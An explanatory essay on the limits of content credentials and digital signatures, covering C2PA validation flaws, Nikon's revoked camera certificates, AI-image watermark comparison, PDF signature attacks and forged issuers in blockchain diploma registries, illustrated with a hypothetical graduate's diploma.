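Goedecke argues that content credentials are of little use until nearly every image has one. The image-analysis website FotoForensics processes about 900,000 pictures a year, and by Goedecke's estimate only around 600 have credentials, nearly all of them AI-made. At that rate, a missing credential isn't suspicious. Goedecke thinks this would change only if every camera and phone signed its photographs by default and every social media company preserved the credentials. In mid-2026, Google's Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed by default. Goedecke expects the system to work well eventually, but only after many years and probably more regulation.

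This argument is strong when a checker tries to draw a conclusion from a missing credential, but weaker when the credential is present. Young and colleagues encourage organisations to sign authentic photographs, transcripts and documents, and honest issuers can benefit from signing long before everyone else does it. If Halvern signs its diplomas in its own name, an employer who trusts its key can verify Solano's diploma today, whatever other universities do.

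Another invented calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose again that 5% of diplomas are forged, that no forgery has a valid signature from the university it names, and that the share of genuine diplomas with such a signature grows over time.

| Genuine diplomas with a signature | Chance that an unsigned diploma is forged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 34% |
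| 99% | 84% |

When only 10% of genuine diplomas are signed, graduates who have a signed one can already prove where it came from, and the others are hardly worse off. Goedecke is right that a missing signature becomes strong evidence only when nearly everyone signs. But that is also when honest people without signatures are in the most danger, such as graduates of a university that closed before it could sign anything. Young and colleagues raise a similar concern about authentic photographs and videos without credentials, including recordings of human rights abuses. An employer can reduce the danger for graduates by asking whether the university signs all its diplomas, and since when.

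Signing everything would also increase the privacy risks for whistleblowers and witnesses. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software, then wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. The provenance data could identify her, even though she never used AI.

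## Valid signatures on false documents

A file can also have an intact credential, pass every check and still mislead its recipient. A signature shows that somebody used a particular key to sign particular bytes, and it verifies even if the statements in those bytes are false. Whoever checks the file therefore needs some other reason to trust what happened before signing.

For Solano's diploma, that includes the exam, the marking and the clerk's entry of the mark as 68. Larkfield's program signs whatever mark it receives. Halvern could prevent some typing errors by having the program read marks directly from the student records, but the diploma would still depend on those records being right and on nobody at the university abusing their access.

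### Documents that arrive as photographs

Employees photograph receipts for expense claims, and bank customers photograph their identity cards to open an account from home. If such a photo is signed, the signature comes from the phone or camera, not from the café or government office that issued the document.

Suppose Solano gets the job, claims £18.40 for a lunch, and photographs the receipt with a phone that signs its pictures. The accounts department can rely on the photograph only if several things are true.

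| What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The phone signed only what its own camera captured | Somebody subverts the phone, and it signs a picture from elsewhere |
| The camera was pointing at a piece of paper | It was pointing at a screen |
| The café issued the receipt | Somebody printed a false one |

An ordinary camera signature is evidence only that the picture came from the camera, and only if the device is secure.

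### The Nikon Z6III

Even the claim about which device took a picture can fail quickly, as Nikon found in 2025. On 27 August, Nikon (2025) released software for its Z6III camera that included the Nikon Authenticity Service, its first product to support C2PA. Photographers could register online and load a certificate onto the camera, which then signed their pictures. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust, and said it would let them "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

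Adam Horshack, a photographer, obtained a valid Nikon signature on a picture from another camera that had no certificate. The flaw let a Nikon camera sign a picture containing image data from elsewhere as its own. Nikon confirmed the problem eight days later. It suspended its authenticity service while it worked on a solution, according to the notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

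PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* describes how, over the following weeks, Horshack also got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. The pug picture is obviously fake, but a signed AI-made receipt would look ordinary.

The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch, including those of photographers who had used the service as intended. It told customers by email that the credentials on their existing pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

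Nikon had little choice but to revoke the certificates, because a signature on a false picture verifies in the same way as one on a real picture. Trusted timestamps can preserve signatures made before a key was stolen, but they would not have helped here because the flaw was presumably present from the first day, so no signatures predated it. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, though common validation tools continued to accept the revoked certificates.

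The service has been offline ever since. Nikon Rumors noted in August 2026 that it was still disabled (*Nikon Image Space is no more*, 2026). The list of changes in the Z6III's October update doesn't mention the service (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, Stout reported in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that it had not yet returned.

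### When the device itself is compromised

The Z6III signed false pictures because of a flaw in one product. A more general problem arises when somebody takes control of a device's operating system. Apple (2026) points out that many systems sign a photograph only after software has processed it, so a compromised operating system can replace the picture before it is signed. A demonstration in August 2026 showed that signing can be subverted this way on a compromised Android phone. Keeping the secret key in a protected chip stops people from copying it, but may not stop the chip from signing a false picture.

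Phone security normally protects the owner from other people. With an expense claim or a bank application, the person with a reason to cheat may be the owner, who can tamper with the phone in private for as long as they like. This makes the problem harder than it is for a newspaper that trusts its own photographers.

C2PA addresses weak signing products through its conformance programme, which gives each product an assurance level, a rating of how well it protects its keys and resists tampering. A bank could demand a higher level for an identity card than a news website demands for a holiday picture. This is a sensible approach, provided that validators show the level and checkers know what to do with it. But a rating can't rule out a flaw that nobody has found yet. It also doesn't cover what the customer photographs, so a photo of a forged receipt taken with a highly rated phone still gets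 a valid signature.

Apple has tried to remove the operating system from the signing process. Its Reference Image mode, introduced on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026, restarts the camera sensor in a special state in which the sensor signs the raw data immediately after capture. The operating system receives the data only afterwards, so a change to the pixels would break the signature. If the photographer wants a viewable picture, Apple's servers check the signature, process the raw data and sign the result.

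Reference Image also establishes both an earliest and a latest time of capture. An ordinary timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain moment, so a customer could photograph a dented car in March and obtain a timestamp in June. Apple's phone collects a signed time token about every 15 minutes on average, includes the latest one in the photograph, and obtains another after capture. An insurer can therefore tell that the customer took the picture between those two times, and not months before the policy began. This is less useful for a receipt, since somebody can photograph an old or forged one at any time.

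Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls this the most reliable approach yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. Gregory has worked on trusted cameras for human rights groups for more than a decade, and on C2PA's analysis of possible harms. Apple also checks whether the raw data looks like the output of its own sensors, and can revoke all the images from a sensor whose results drift too far. The feature seems a strong defence against compromised phones, but it covers only two expensive models and only people who turn the mode on, so an accounts department can't expect it for receipts any time soon.

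### Photographs of screens

Securing the sensor does not stop someone from using the older trick of photographing a picture on a screen. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised this objection when Apple published its design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis checks for photographed screens, although specialist camera apps have checked for them for some time.

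Some Sony cameras instead record depth when they take a photo. A face's nose is closer to the lens than its ears, while a screen is flat. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can therefore report that the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject. Sony had offered the system to news organisations since 2023, and opened it to individual photographers on 2 December 2026 for $24.99 a year. Stout points out that the system may be unable to reach a result in some conditions.

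Depth sensors work well for checking news photographs and insurance claims because they can distinguish a crumpled bumper from a screen showing one. They work poorly for documents because most documents are flat too. A sensor that warned about every flat surface would warn about genuine diplomas and receipts. Even a sensor that could distinguish paper from a screen could not distinguish a genuine receipt from a forged one on the same kind of paper. To check an identity card, a bank would do better to look for features of the card itself, such as a chip with the government's signature.

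### The Integrity Clash

A false picture can get a valid credential without a hacked camera or a photographed screen. Nemecek and colleagues studied what happens when software signs an AI-made image without disclosing where it came from. They call the resulting contradiction between the image's content credential and its watermark the Integrity Clash.

The researchers generated 500 images with AI and made seven sets from them. The first set had neither a watermark nor a manifest, and the second had only a watermark that identified the images as synthetic. The third had the watermark and an accurate manifest that disclosed the AI origin. The fourth had a misleading manifest, which recorded only that somebody had edited the image in a photo program. The other three sets also used the misleading manifest, but the researchers first compressed the images, cropped them or simulated the quality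 loss from a screenshot. Of the 3,500 test images, 2,000 had a misleading manifest.

All 500 images in the fourth set passed the cryptographic check, which confirmed that nobody had changed the manifest, and the watermark detector recognised all 500 as AI-made. Both results were correct, but no part of the process compared them.

The researchers also submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public validation website. When the image had no manifest, the website reported no credential. With the honest manifest, it identified the image as AI-generated. With the misleading manifest, it displayed the image as human-edited and didn't mention AI. The website did warn that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They expect a certificate from a recognised authority would remove this warning, but they did not test one.

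According to Nemecek and colleagues, C2PA's rules allow a true record to omit the most important fact about an image, which is where it came from. Software that creates an image has to record the kind of source. But a program that opens an existing image can record only that somebody edited it, since the program may have no information about the image's origin and doesn't have to look for a watermark.

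### Comparing the manifest with the watermark

The researchers' solution is to run both checks and compare the answers.

| Manifest | AI watermark | What the comparison gives |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | No evidence either way |
| Missing or invalid | Found | Evidence of AI, but no history |
| Valid | Not found | Only the manifest to go on |
| Valid, and discloses AI | Found | Two consistent answers |
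| Valid, but doesn't disclose AI | Found | A contradiction |

This comparison correctly classified all 3,500 images. The perfect score is less surprising once one knows how the watermark worked. It contained 256 bits, and the researchers counted it as present if the detector read at least 75% of them correctly, which is 192. For an image without a watermark, each bit is roughly a coin toss, so the detector should get about 128 right. The standard deviation, a measure of how far such results usually spread, is:

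√(256 × ½ × ½) = 8

The threshold of 192 is eight standard deviations above 128. If the bits behave like independent coin tosses, an unmarked image would reach it less than once in a quadrillion tries. The detector read 99.9% of the bits correctly on average in the unaltered watermarked images, and never less than 90% after compression, cropping or the simulated screenshot.

Real detectors can do worse. Google opened its SynthID detector to general use worldwide in October 2026, according to *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026) on the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch, so a checker could compare the detector's result with the manifest by hand. But later that month the British fact-checker Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the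 tool after the investigation.

Since most signed pictures are probably honest, even rare false alarms could outnumber the fakes. A contradiction that the detector correctly finds can also have an innocent explanation. Solano might, for example, use an AI tool to remove a shadow from the picture of her receipt and then crop it in another program. An insurer or employer should treat a contradiction as a reason to ask for the original photograph.

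A more serious limitation is that the comparison only works if there is a watermark to find. Nemecek and colleagues used a single robust watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, and controlled both the signing and the detection. They acknowledge that ordinary editing could remove a weaker watermark and leave only the misleading manifest, which they consider more dangerous than the contradiction because the comparison cannot detect it. Many generators may not add a watermark. They cite an earlier survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking, though that was before the EU's marking rule took effect.

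They also suggest that C2PA could require signing software to look for an existing watermark before it issues a manifest. This would catch the problem earlier and spare the checker some work. But the software would need access to many companies' detectors, which those companies often restrict. The study tested only images. The idea would help less with forged PDFs, since short documents are hard to watermark.

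### "It never certified truth"

C2PA can reply that it never promised to certify truth, only a well-formed and untampered record. Sony, which co-chairs C2PA, similarly states that its reports verify how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true. Google Messages now displays content credentials on Android phones but doesn't indicate whether something is real or fake, according to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026). Poynter, a journalism institute, compares the credentials to a nutrition label.

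This is a fair answer to the forged paper receipt. The phone correctly recorded that it had taken a photograph, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to check the receipt against the café's accounts. The same answer only partly addresses the Integrity Clash. A record of editing isn't a guarantee of a complete history, but a person who sees a picture described as human-edited will naturally assume that it wasn't made by AI.

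Nikon's signature promised that a photograph came from a Nikon camera, not that it showed the truth about the world. The signed picture of a pug did not come from a Nikon camera, so even this limited promise failed. C2PA could fairly say that the fault lay in Nikon's product and not in the standard, but that distinction is of little use to a checker who sees only a valid signature.

It is often safer not to rely on a photograph of a document. If Halvern has signed Solano's diploma, a photograph of it carries the phone's signature instead of the university's, which is much weaker evidence of where the degree came from, so her employer should ask for the signed PDF. A café is unlikely to sign its receipts, but Solano probably paid by card, and the accounts department can check whether £18.40 went to that café on that day.

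## Weaknesses in how content credentials are validated

The signature on Nikon's pug picture was mathematically correct, but the camera had signed the wrong thing. A validator's own checks can also go wrong. Solano's employer relies on a validator to report whether Larkfield's certificate is good, when the program signed the diploma, and whether anyone has changed the file since. A validator can follow C2PA's rules and still mislead the employer on any of these three points.

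Most of the evidence comes from a 2026 security analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, but one member works at the US National Security Agency and another, Neal Krawetz, runs FotoForensics and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also tested Google's Pixel 10 phone, which C2PA listed as a conforming product at the highest assurance level.

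### What the researchers tested

The study includes the first formal protocol analysis of C2PA. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, such as those between Larkfield's program, a timestamp authority and the employer's validator. In a formal analysis, researchers describe the protocol as a mathematical model and use software to search through every way it could run. The model normally includes an attacker who can intercept and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, which planned the project, chose this method because it can find structural weaknesses before anyone builds a product. Its members had already used the method on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections.

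One property to test is agreement. For Solano's diploma, full agreement would mean:

V accepts (A, t) ⇒ G signed A and obtained t

UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), the summary of a presentation by Golaszewski and Krawetz, reports that the models showed strong agreement on the set of assertions but not on the timestamp. If the employer's validator accepts an assertion, Larkfield's program signed it, but if it accepts a timestamp, that may not be the one the program obtained.

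The study covers five security goals. C2PA claims two of them, and the researchers added the other three because they consider them essential for any such system.

| Goal | Set by | For the diploma |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | The validator detects tampering with the manifest |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | The validator detects changes outside the excluded ranges |
| Timestamp agreement | The researchers | Larkfield's program and the validator agree on the timestamp |
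| Validator consistency | The researchers | Validators that use the same version and trust lists agree |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | The validator detects a change to any part of the file |

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals, a harsher verdict than the formal result alone would justify. In the February summary, Golaszewski and Krawetz said that C2PA achieved its limited goal of making assertions tamper-evident. The later verdict seems to depend on compromised keys. If a validator accepts a key known to be stolen, the thief can sign a new manifest with any assertions they like, and all five goals fail.

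C2PA's security document assumes that attackers don't have the secret keys, although they may try to get them. Certificate authorities revoke certificates precisely because keys do get stolen or misused. C2PA could argue that its two goals hold as long as keys stay secret, but that would be a weak defence of a validator that ignores a revocation.

It is largely fair to judge C2PA on how well it protects timestamps, because the standard states that validation will detect attempts to tamper with any data stored in a manifest, where the timestamp is normally kept. Judging it on strong file integrity is more debatable, since C2PA leaves some bytes unprotected on purpose, which suggests its designers may not have set that goal.

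### Timestamps outside the signature

The signature on Solano's diploma protects the manifest and, through the hard binding, the file. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so somebody can replace the timestamp and the signature will still verify. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the timestamp of a test image, and a public validation website displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. They also found that conforming validators may accept conflicting timestamps.

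A false date could make Solano's genuine diploma look suspicious, though it wouldn't change her mark. For example, a degree from June 2026 could seem to have been signed two years later. The researchers similarly warn that competing timestamps let an attacker cast doubt on where a file came from. The problem is more serious for evidence in court or an insurance photograph, where the date itself may be in dispute.

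C2PA keeps the timestamp outside the signed data because a program can't get a timestamp for a signature it hasn't made yet. In its September 2025 reply to common criticisms, C2PA adds that programs sometimes sign offline and have to obtain the timestamp later. It compares its approach to the EU's standards for advanced signatures, which have one level for timestamped signatures and another for long-term archiving. This explains the design well, but not why a validator should display a replaceable date without a warning.

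Golaszewski and colleagues propose including a timestamped statement among the signed assertions, where nobody could alter it unnoticed. Signing programs can already include their own claimed time in the signed data. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2025) lets validators check that this time is not later than the trusted timestamp, but doesn't require them to. An employer who sees a long gap between the two times could ask Halvern when it issued the diploma.

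### Revoked certificates that still pass

Months after Nikon revoked its certificates, Golaszewski and colleagues gave two conforming validators an AI image that a Nikon Z6III had signed. Adobe's Inspect wrongly reported the signature as valid, while a validator called Verifieddit correctly reported it as invalid. They found that neither validator mentioned the revocation.

C2PA's rules allow a validator to call a manifest valid without knowing whether the certificate has been revoked. If the manifest contains no usable status report, the validator may ask the certificate authority online, but it doesn't have to. C2PA defines a separate code for each outcome.

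| What the validator knows | C2PA's code | Can the manifest be "valid"? |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate was not revoked at signing | `signingCredential.ocsp.notRevoked` | Yes |
| It chose not to ask | `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped` | Yes |
| It asked and got no response | `signingCredential.ocsp.inaccessible` | Yes |
| The authority does not know the status | `signingCredential.ocsp.unknown` | Yes |
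| The certificate was revoked | `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` | No |

The middle three codes are only informational. If an authority offers no way to check for revocation, the validator must treat the certificate as not revoked. The employer may therefore see "valid" both when the authority has confirmed the certificate and when nobody has checked.

C2PA made the online query optional because it could reveal to an observer which file somebody is checking. The authority could instead publish a list of all its revoked certificates. C2PA forbids signing programs from using such lists, arguing that they can be large and validators would need to download one for each authority. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that lists protect privacy much better. They seem to be right, because an authority that sees somebody download the whole list can't tell which certificate they care about. W3C's status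 lists for diplomas rely on the same idea. Download size is a real drawback, but a validator could fetch the list once and use it for many files.

C2PA recommends storing a status report in the manifest, which avoids the privacy problem and helps an employer who is offline. However, a report from June 2026 can't include a revocation from that November.

C2PA's rules also keep a signature valid if a trusted timestamp shows it was made before the certificate was revoked. With a flaw like Nikon's, forgeries signed before the revocation would still pass validation unless the certificate authority backdated the revocation to the day the flaw appeared.

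Goedecke is more optimistic about C2PA as a whole and considers it fairly robust, apart from physical attacks on cameras, because validators must check that a certificate leads back to the official trust list, which contained only 26 certificates in mid-2026. This check is good protection against forgers who make their own certificates, but not against those who steal one from a recognised authority, because a stolen certificate also leads back to the list.

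If somebody stole Larkfield's key, a forged Halvern diploma could pass some validators even after the authority had revoked Larkfield's certificate. An employer should look for explicit confirmation that the certificate was not revoked, as well as the word "valid". Even that confirmation would not show whether Solano earned the degree.

### Bytes that the signature does not protect

A camera can record where it took a picture, and the owner may later want to remove the location without losing the rest of the credential. C2PA therefore lets signing software exclude some bytes from the hard binding. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of the phone's pictures, and a conforming validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without detecting the change.

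C2PA's definition allowed the validator to accept the picture, because weak file integrity doesn't cover excluded bytes. But the validator should not have shown an unprotected location beside a successful result, because most people would assume that the signature covered the location too. Golaszewski and Krawetz determined that Google's Pixel 10 also complied with the specification, even though its first version left important metadata out of the signed claim.

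The researchers propose protecting the whole file and using additional signatures for later removals. An owner could then delete location data, but nobody could replace it unnoticed. C2PA has so far moved towards more flexibility. Version 2.2 let software exclude ordinary metadata sections, and the change list for version 2.3 includes new exclusion ranges for another of C2PA's hashing methods. Buchanan (2026) pointed out in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* that version 2.4 still allowed exclusions.

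The visible text of Solano's diploma should be safe if Larkfield's program excludes only what C2PA permits, but the file's metadata may not be. Recruitment software might display "Halvern University" from the author field next to a green tick, even though the signature may not cover that field. The problem is more serious for an insurer checking photographs, because the recorded location of a damaged car may decide whether the insurer pays a claim. Halvern could close most of the gap in its diplomas by adding an ordinary PDF signature after the manifest, because that signature also covers the rest of the PDF.

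### Validators that disagree

When the researchers ran the same image through several widely used validators, some reported it as valid and others as invalid. The validators also produced conflicting results about whether AI had generated an image. One employer might therefore reject Solano after getting a bad result for her diploma, while another hires her after checking the same file with a different validator.

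Validators can legitimately disagree, since an employer that has added Halvern to its private address book should get a different result from one that hasn't. Golaszewski and colleagues therefore require validators to agree only if they use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists. The researchers still found inconsistent results, which they blame on missing information and overly liberal rules. In version 2.2, for example, a manifest didn't record which version of the specification its maker had followed, and validators could ignore some malformed fields.

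C2PA addressed part of this in version 2.3 of its specification. Signing software can now declare which version it used, and software that validates an earlier file can record the version and trust list behind its result. This should help explain why two validators disagree. But the declarations are optional, and a validator may still skip parts of a manifest that it doesn't support. C2PA advises validators to notify users when this happens, which an employer would need to know before relying on the result.

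Ordinary programming errors can also cause disagreement. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (November 2026) reported on an update to a content-credentials tool for Drupal, software for building websites. The update fixed several errors that could lead to an incorrect verdict on whether to trust a signed file, but important limitations remained. The update was an early test release, so some errors were to be expected.

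The conformance programme is supposed to catch such problems. To take part, companies sign a legal agreement and submit evidence, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. The programme's detailed security requirements are for products that create credentials.

Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme has no security requirements for validators and relies largely on companies' own reports. They say that nobody examines how a product works or reads its source code. If so, an employer has little reason to prefer a validator because it is labelled "conforming". They recommend independent security audits, which would be slower and more expensive but much more likely to reveal that a validator accepts revoked certificates.

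### Credentials that stop validating with age

The errors above mostly help forgers, but a credential that expires too soon hurts honest people. Arizona's Secretary of State, whose office runs the state's elections, signed an image as part of a C2PA pilot programme. The image validated in January 2025. A year later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that the unchanged file failed in both Adobe's Inspect and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

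US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months and lenders to keep certain financial records for 25 months. The Arizona image didn't last as long as either period, and Solano may need her diploma for 40 years.

People can validate a manifest after its certificate expires only if the signing program also obtained a trusted timestamp, which the C2PA specification makes optional. Some of C2PA's own statements make manifests sound more durable than this. In its security document, C2PA says that people can validate manifests "indefinitely", whether or not the certificates later expire. An example in version 2.2 of the specification likewise says that a manifest from a camera "would remain valid indefinitely".

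Changes to the trust lists can also affect older files. Until it froze its interim list, C2PA planned for the Verify website to keep showing manifests from signers on that list as trusted, with a note that they used an older trust model. A validator that uses only the new official list may not recognise a signer from the interim list, even if the signature is valid.

Halvern can avoid the simplest failure by ensuring that Larkfield's program obtains a timestamp for every diploma. Under C2PA's rules, the timestamp remains valid after the timestamp authority's certificate expires. But a timestamp can't guarantee that a diploma will be usable for 40 years. C2PA may have to remove a hash or signature method from its lists if the method becomes unsafe, and validators must then refuse it. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break all the signature methods in version 2.3, and C2PA excludes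 such attacks from the scope of its security document.

C2PA lets people add timestamps over the years, so that a newer protection can take over before an older one fails. An archive could easily do this for its own files, but Solano's diploma is on her laptop, and neither she nor Halvern is likely to remember to renew its timestamp. A more practical option is for Halvern to issue a newly signed copy whenever a graduate asks for one, though it can do so only as long as it exists and keeps its records. An employer who finds an expired credential should contact the university, since expiry alone is not evidence of forgery.

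### What C2PA has changed

C2PA was answering earlier critics in its paper, which it published seven months before the study. C2PA doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to the study. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Buchanan was still discussing version 2.4 in October 2026, and there is no sign of a later version that resolves those concerns.

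In the same paper, C2PA said it had not requested any independent reviews of its specifications. It knew of two published reviews, one by the US standards agency NIST and one by the National Security Agency and its foreign partners. This is not much outside scrutiny for a standard that governments may soon write into law. C2PA does accept reports of security flaws, and it acknowledges in its security document that the specification may contain mistakes.

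None of the five findings is a flaw in the hash functions or signatures, and most of the proposed repairs change what validators must check and what they show the user. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea that could become widely useful, but they advise against relying on it yet when the stakes are high. That advice is reasonable, and it should also apply to a diploma if a content credential is the only evidence that the diploma is genuine.

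### Earlier flaws in PDF signatures

Ordinary PDF signatures, which Halvern might prefer because the technology is older, had serious validation problems of their own. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany documented these between 2019 and 2021. In *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (2019), Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues showed that they could alter the visible content of signed documents without triggering a proper warning in 21 of 22 PDF viewers, including Adobe's, and in six of eight online validation services. The title refers to a document signed by Amazon that they had altered to promise an enormous refund.

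The mathematics of the signatures was sound here too. The researchers suggested that the viewers failed because there was no standard procedure for verifying a PDF signature, so each company had invented its own. They proposed a standard procedure and helped the companies fix their products.

Two further studies in 2021 found problems that the repairs had not covered. In *Shadow Attacks*, Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann showed that 16 of 29 viewers could miss changes to a signed document if an attacker had prepared it to allow them before it was signed. The changes used legitimate PDF features, which made them harder to block. *Breaking the Specification*, by Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, examined certifying signatures, which permit certain later changes. Only two of 26 applications resisted all the attacks. Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released fixes.

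| Published | What the researchers tested | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ordinary signatures in PDF viewers | 21 of 22 |
| 2019 | Ordinary signatures in online services | 6 of 8 |
| 2021 | Signed documents prepared in advance | 16 of 29 |
| 2021 | Certifying signatures | 24 of 26 |

These counts are for old versions of the software, and an employer with an up-to-date PDF reader is much better protected. They also suggest that C2PA's problems are fairly normal for a young standard and that outside testing can lead to fixes. But PDF signatures had been in use for nearly 20 years before anyone tested them this thoroughly, so age alone is poor evidence that a method is secure.

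The research also gives Halvern a reason to add the manifest before it certifies the PDF, because it can then forbid later changes altogether.

### Badges on the page

C2PA has a small icon that websites and programs can display when a file has a content credential. The icon is a picture that anybody can copy into a document. If Solano's diploma has the icon in the corner with the word "verified" beside it, the employer knows only that whoever laid out the page put it there. The same is true of a green tick, a drawing of a padlock or a screenshot of a successful validation.

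An icon is useful evidence only when a trusted validator displays it outside the document, after running the checks. Even then, the employer should read the text next to it. C2PA lets validators show the signer's logo, which comes from the signer's certificate if it contains one and otherwise from any source the validator's developer chooses. A familiar logo is therefore weaker evidence than the signer's name and a "trusted" result. C2PA also warns that attackers may put text in a manifest that looks like something else, so names need some care too.

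People may also read too much into a genuine icon. Golaszewski and colleagues say that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's supporters have sometimes overstated what the technology can do. If an employer believes from an advertisement that the icon means "real", a genuine icon on a false diploma will do more harm than no icon.

Many documents come with a button or link for checking them. These can lead to a website the forger controls, like the imitation "verify" buttons that Blockcerts warns about. An employer checking a diploma should save the file and open it in a validator the employer has chosen.

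## Forged issuers and wrongly issued diplomas in blockchain registries

Even with well-chosen software, an employer can get the wrong answer about a blockchain diploma, because a ledger shows which key signed an entry but not who holds that key. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can add a hash to Bitcoin or Ethereum. The computers that maintain these ledgers check that the sender can pay and that the signature matches the sender's key, but not whether the sender is a university. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, which protects both Halvern's diplomas and a forger's from tampering.

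If a forger creates both a Halvern diploma and its ledger entry, the two will match. Zonneveld and colleagues point out that the real university gets no notice when someone else uses its name this way.

In a Blockcerts forum thread titled *Blockchain-based certificate...useless?*, a user called Justin wrote that an employer would have to call MIT to check whether an address belonged to it, although the system was supposed to make that call unnecessary. Justin thought the registry could even make matters worse, because an entry on the Bitcoin blockchain would make a crude forgery more credible.

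### A degree from the researchers' own university

Baldi and colleagues at the Università Politecnica delle Marche in Italy showed in 2019 that a diploma with a forged issuer could pass verification. They made a certificate for a master's degree in electronic engineering in their own university's name, without the university's involvement, and submitted it to the Blockcerts Universal Verifier, a public checking tool, which accepted it. The results page displayed the university's name and logo, the degree, the supposed graduate and the date of issue.

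The verifier confirmed that the key on the web page listing the issuer's keys matched the key behind the ledger entry, but it did not check that the page belonged to the university. The other tests worked as designed. The hash matched, and the certificate was not on a revocation list. The Ethereum transaction cost the researchers about 13 US cents, so the fee is no obstacle to a forger.

Revocation wouldn't have helped the university either. The verifier finds the list of revoked certificates through the certificate itself, so nothing directs it to a list that the real university keeps.

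### What the Blockcerts developers said and changed

Two Blockcerts developers, Kim and downie, told Justin that the software doesn't rely on the ledger address alone but also compares it with the issuer's web page. They quoted the verification rule that Blockcerts follows, which ends with an instruction to make sure that the key's owner is "a trusted entity". Baldi and colleagues' certificate passed because the verifier had no way to do this without a list of trusted universities or a person who could confirm the owner.

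Another user asked what would stop someone from posing as MIT with a web address like "M1T-MediaLabs", where a digit replaces a letter. Nobody in the thread answered. Baldi and colleagues also posted a summary of their findings on the forum, which seems to have received no public reply.

The developers planned to replace the web page with decentralised identifiers (DIDs), mainly because they worried that an issuer's website might go offline. An organisation can create a DID for itself and link it to a public key, often on a blockchain. Newer versions of Blockcerts use W3C's Verifiable Credentials format, which allows an issuer to identify itself with a DID. A university's DID can outlast its website, but using DIDs would not alone have exposed the forged engineering degree, because a forger can create one too.

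### The same weakness at Block.co

About six years later, Baldi and two colleagues found a similar weakness in Block.co. Zonneveld and colleagues again made a false degree certificate from their own university, and Block.co's website reported that the document was intact and the issuer authentic. The verifier had not compared the issuer's name with Block.co's own list of institutions or checked that the web address given for the issuer belonged to the university.

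The one visible difference was the number of confirmations of the issuer's identity. A genuine certificate in the study received two, from Block.co's list and the issuer's web address, while the forgery received only the one from the web address. An employer who had never seen a genuine result would have had no reason to expect two.

The researchers reported the flaw to Block.co on 6 May 2025. When they tested the same forged certificate again on 20 May 2026, it still passed. They wrote to Block.co again on 3 June, and the company then confirmed the flaw and suspended its verification service while it reviewed the problem.

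Zonneveld and colleagues call the weakness an inherent limitation of this approach to certification, and expect similar attacks to work on other systems that use it. They are right about any registry where issuers vouch for themselves, because hashing cannot show that a self-declared name is true. But they tested only Block.co, and part of the failure there was avoidable. Block.co already had a list of institutions it had checked, and it could have warned users whenever an issuer was not confirmed by that list, which is the first remedy the researchers propose. The warning would have given the employer a good reason to call the university, though it wouldn't have identified who made the false degree.

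### Who can vouch for the issuer

The stronger remedies all rely on somebody outside the file to connect a key with a real university.

| Remedy | Whom the employer has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate authority | The authority that checked the university | An impersonator deceives the authority |
| A record in the university's web domain | The companies that register and manage domains | Somebody registers a similar name |
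| A decentralised identifier | Whoever confirms that the identifier is the university's | A forger gives their own identifier the university's name |
| A list of accredited issuers | The body that keeps the list | An accredited school sells diplomas |

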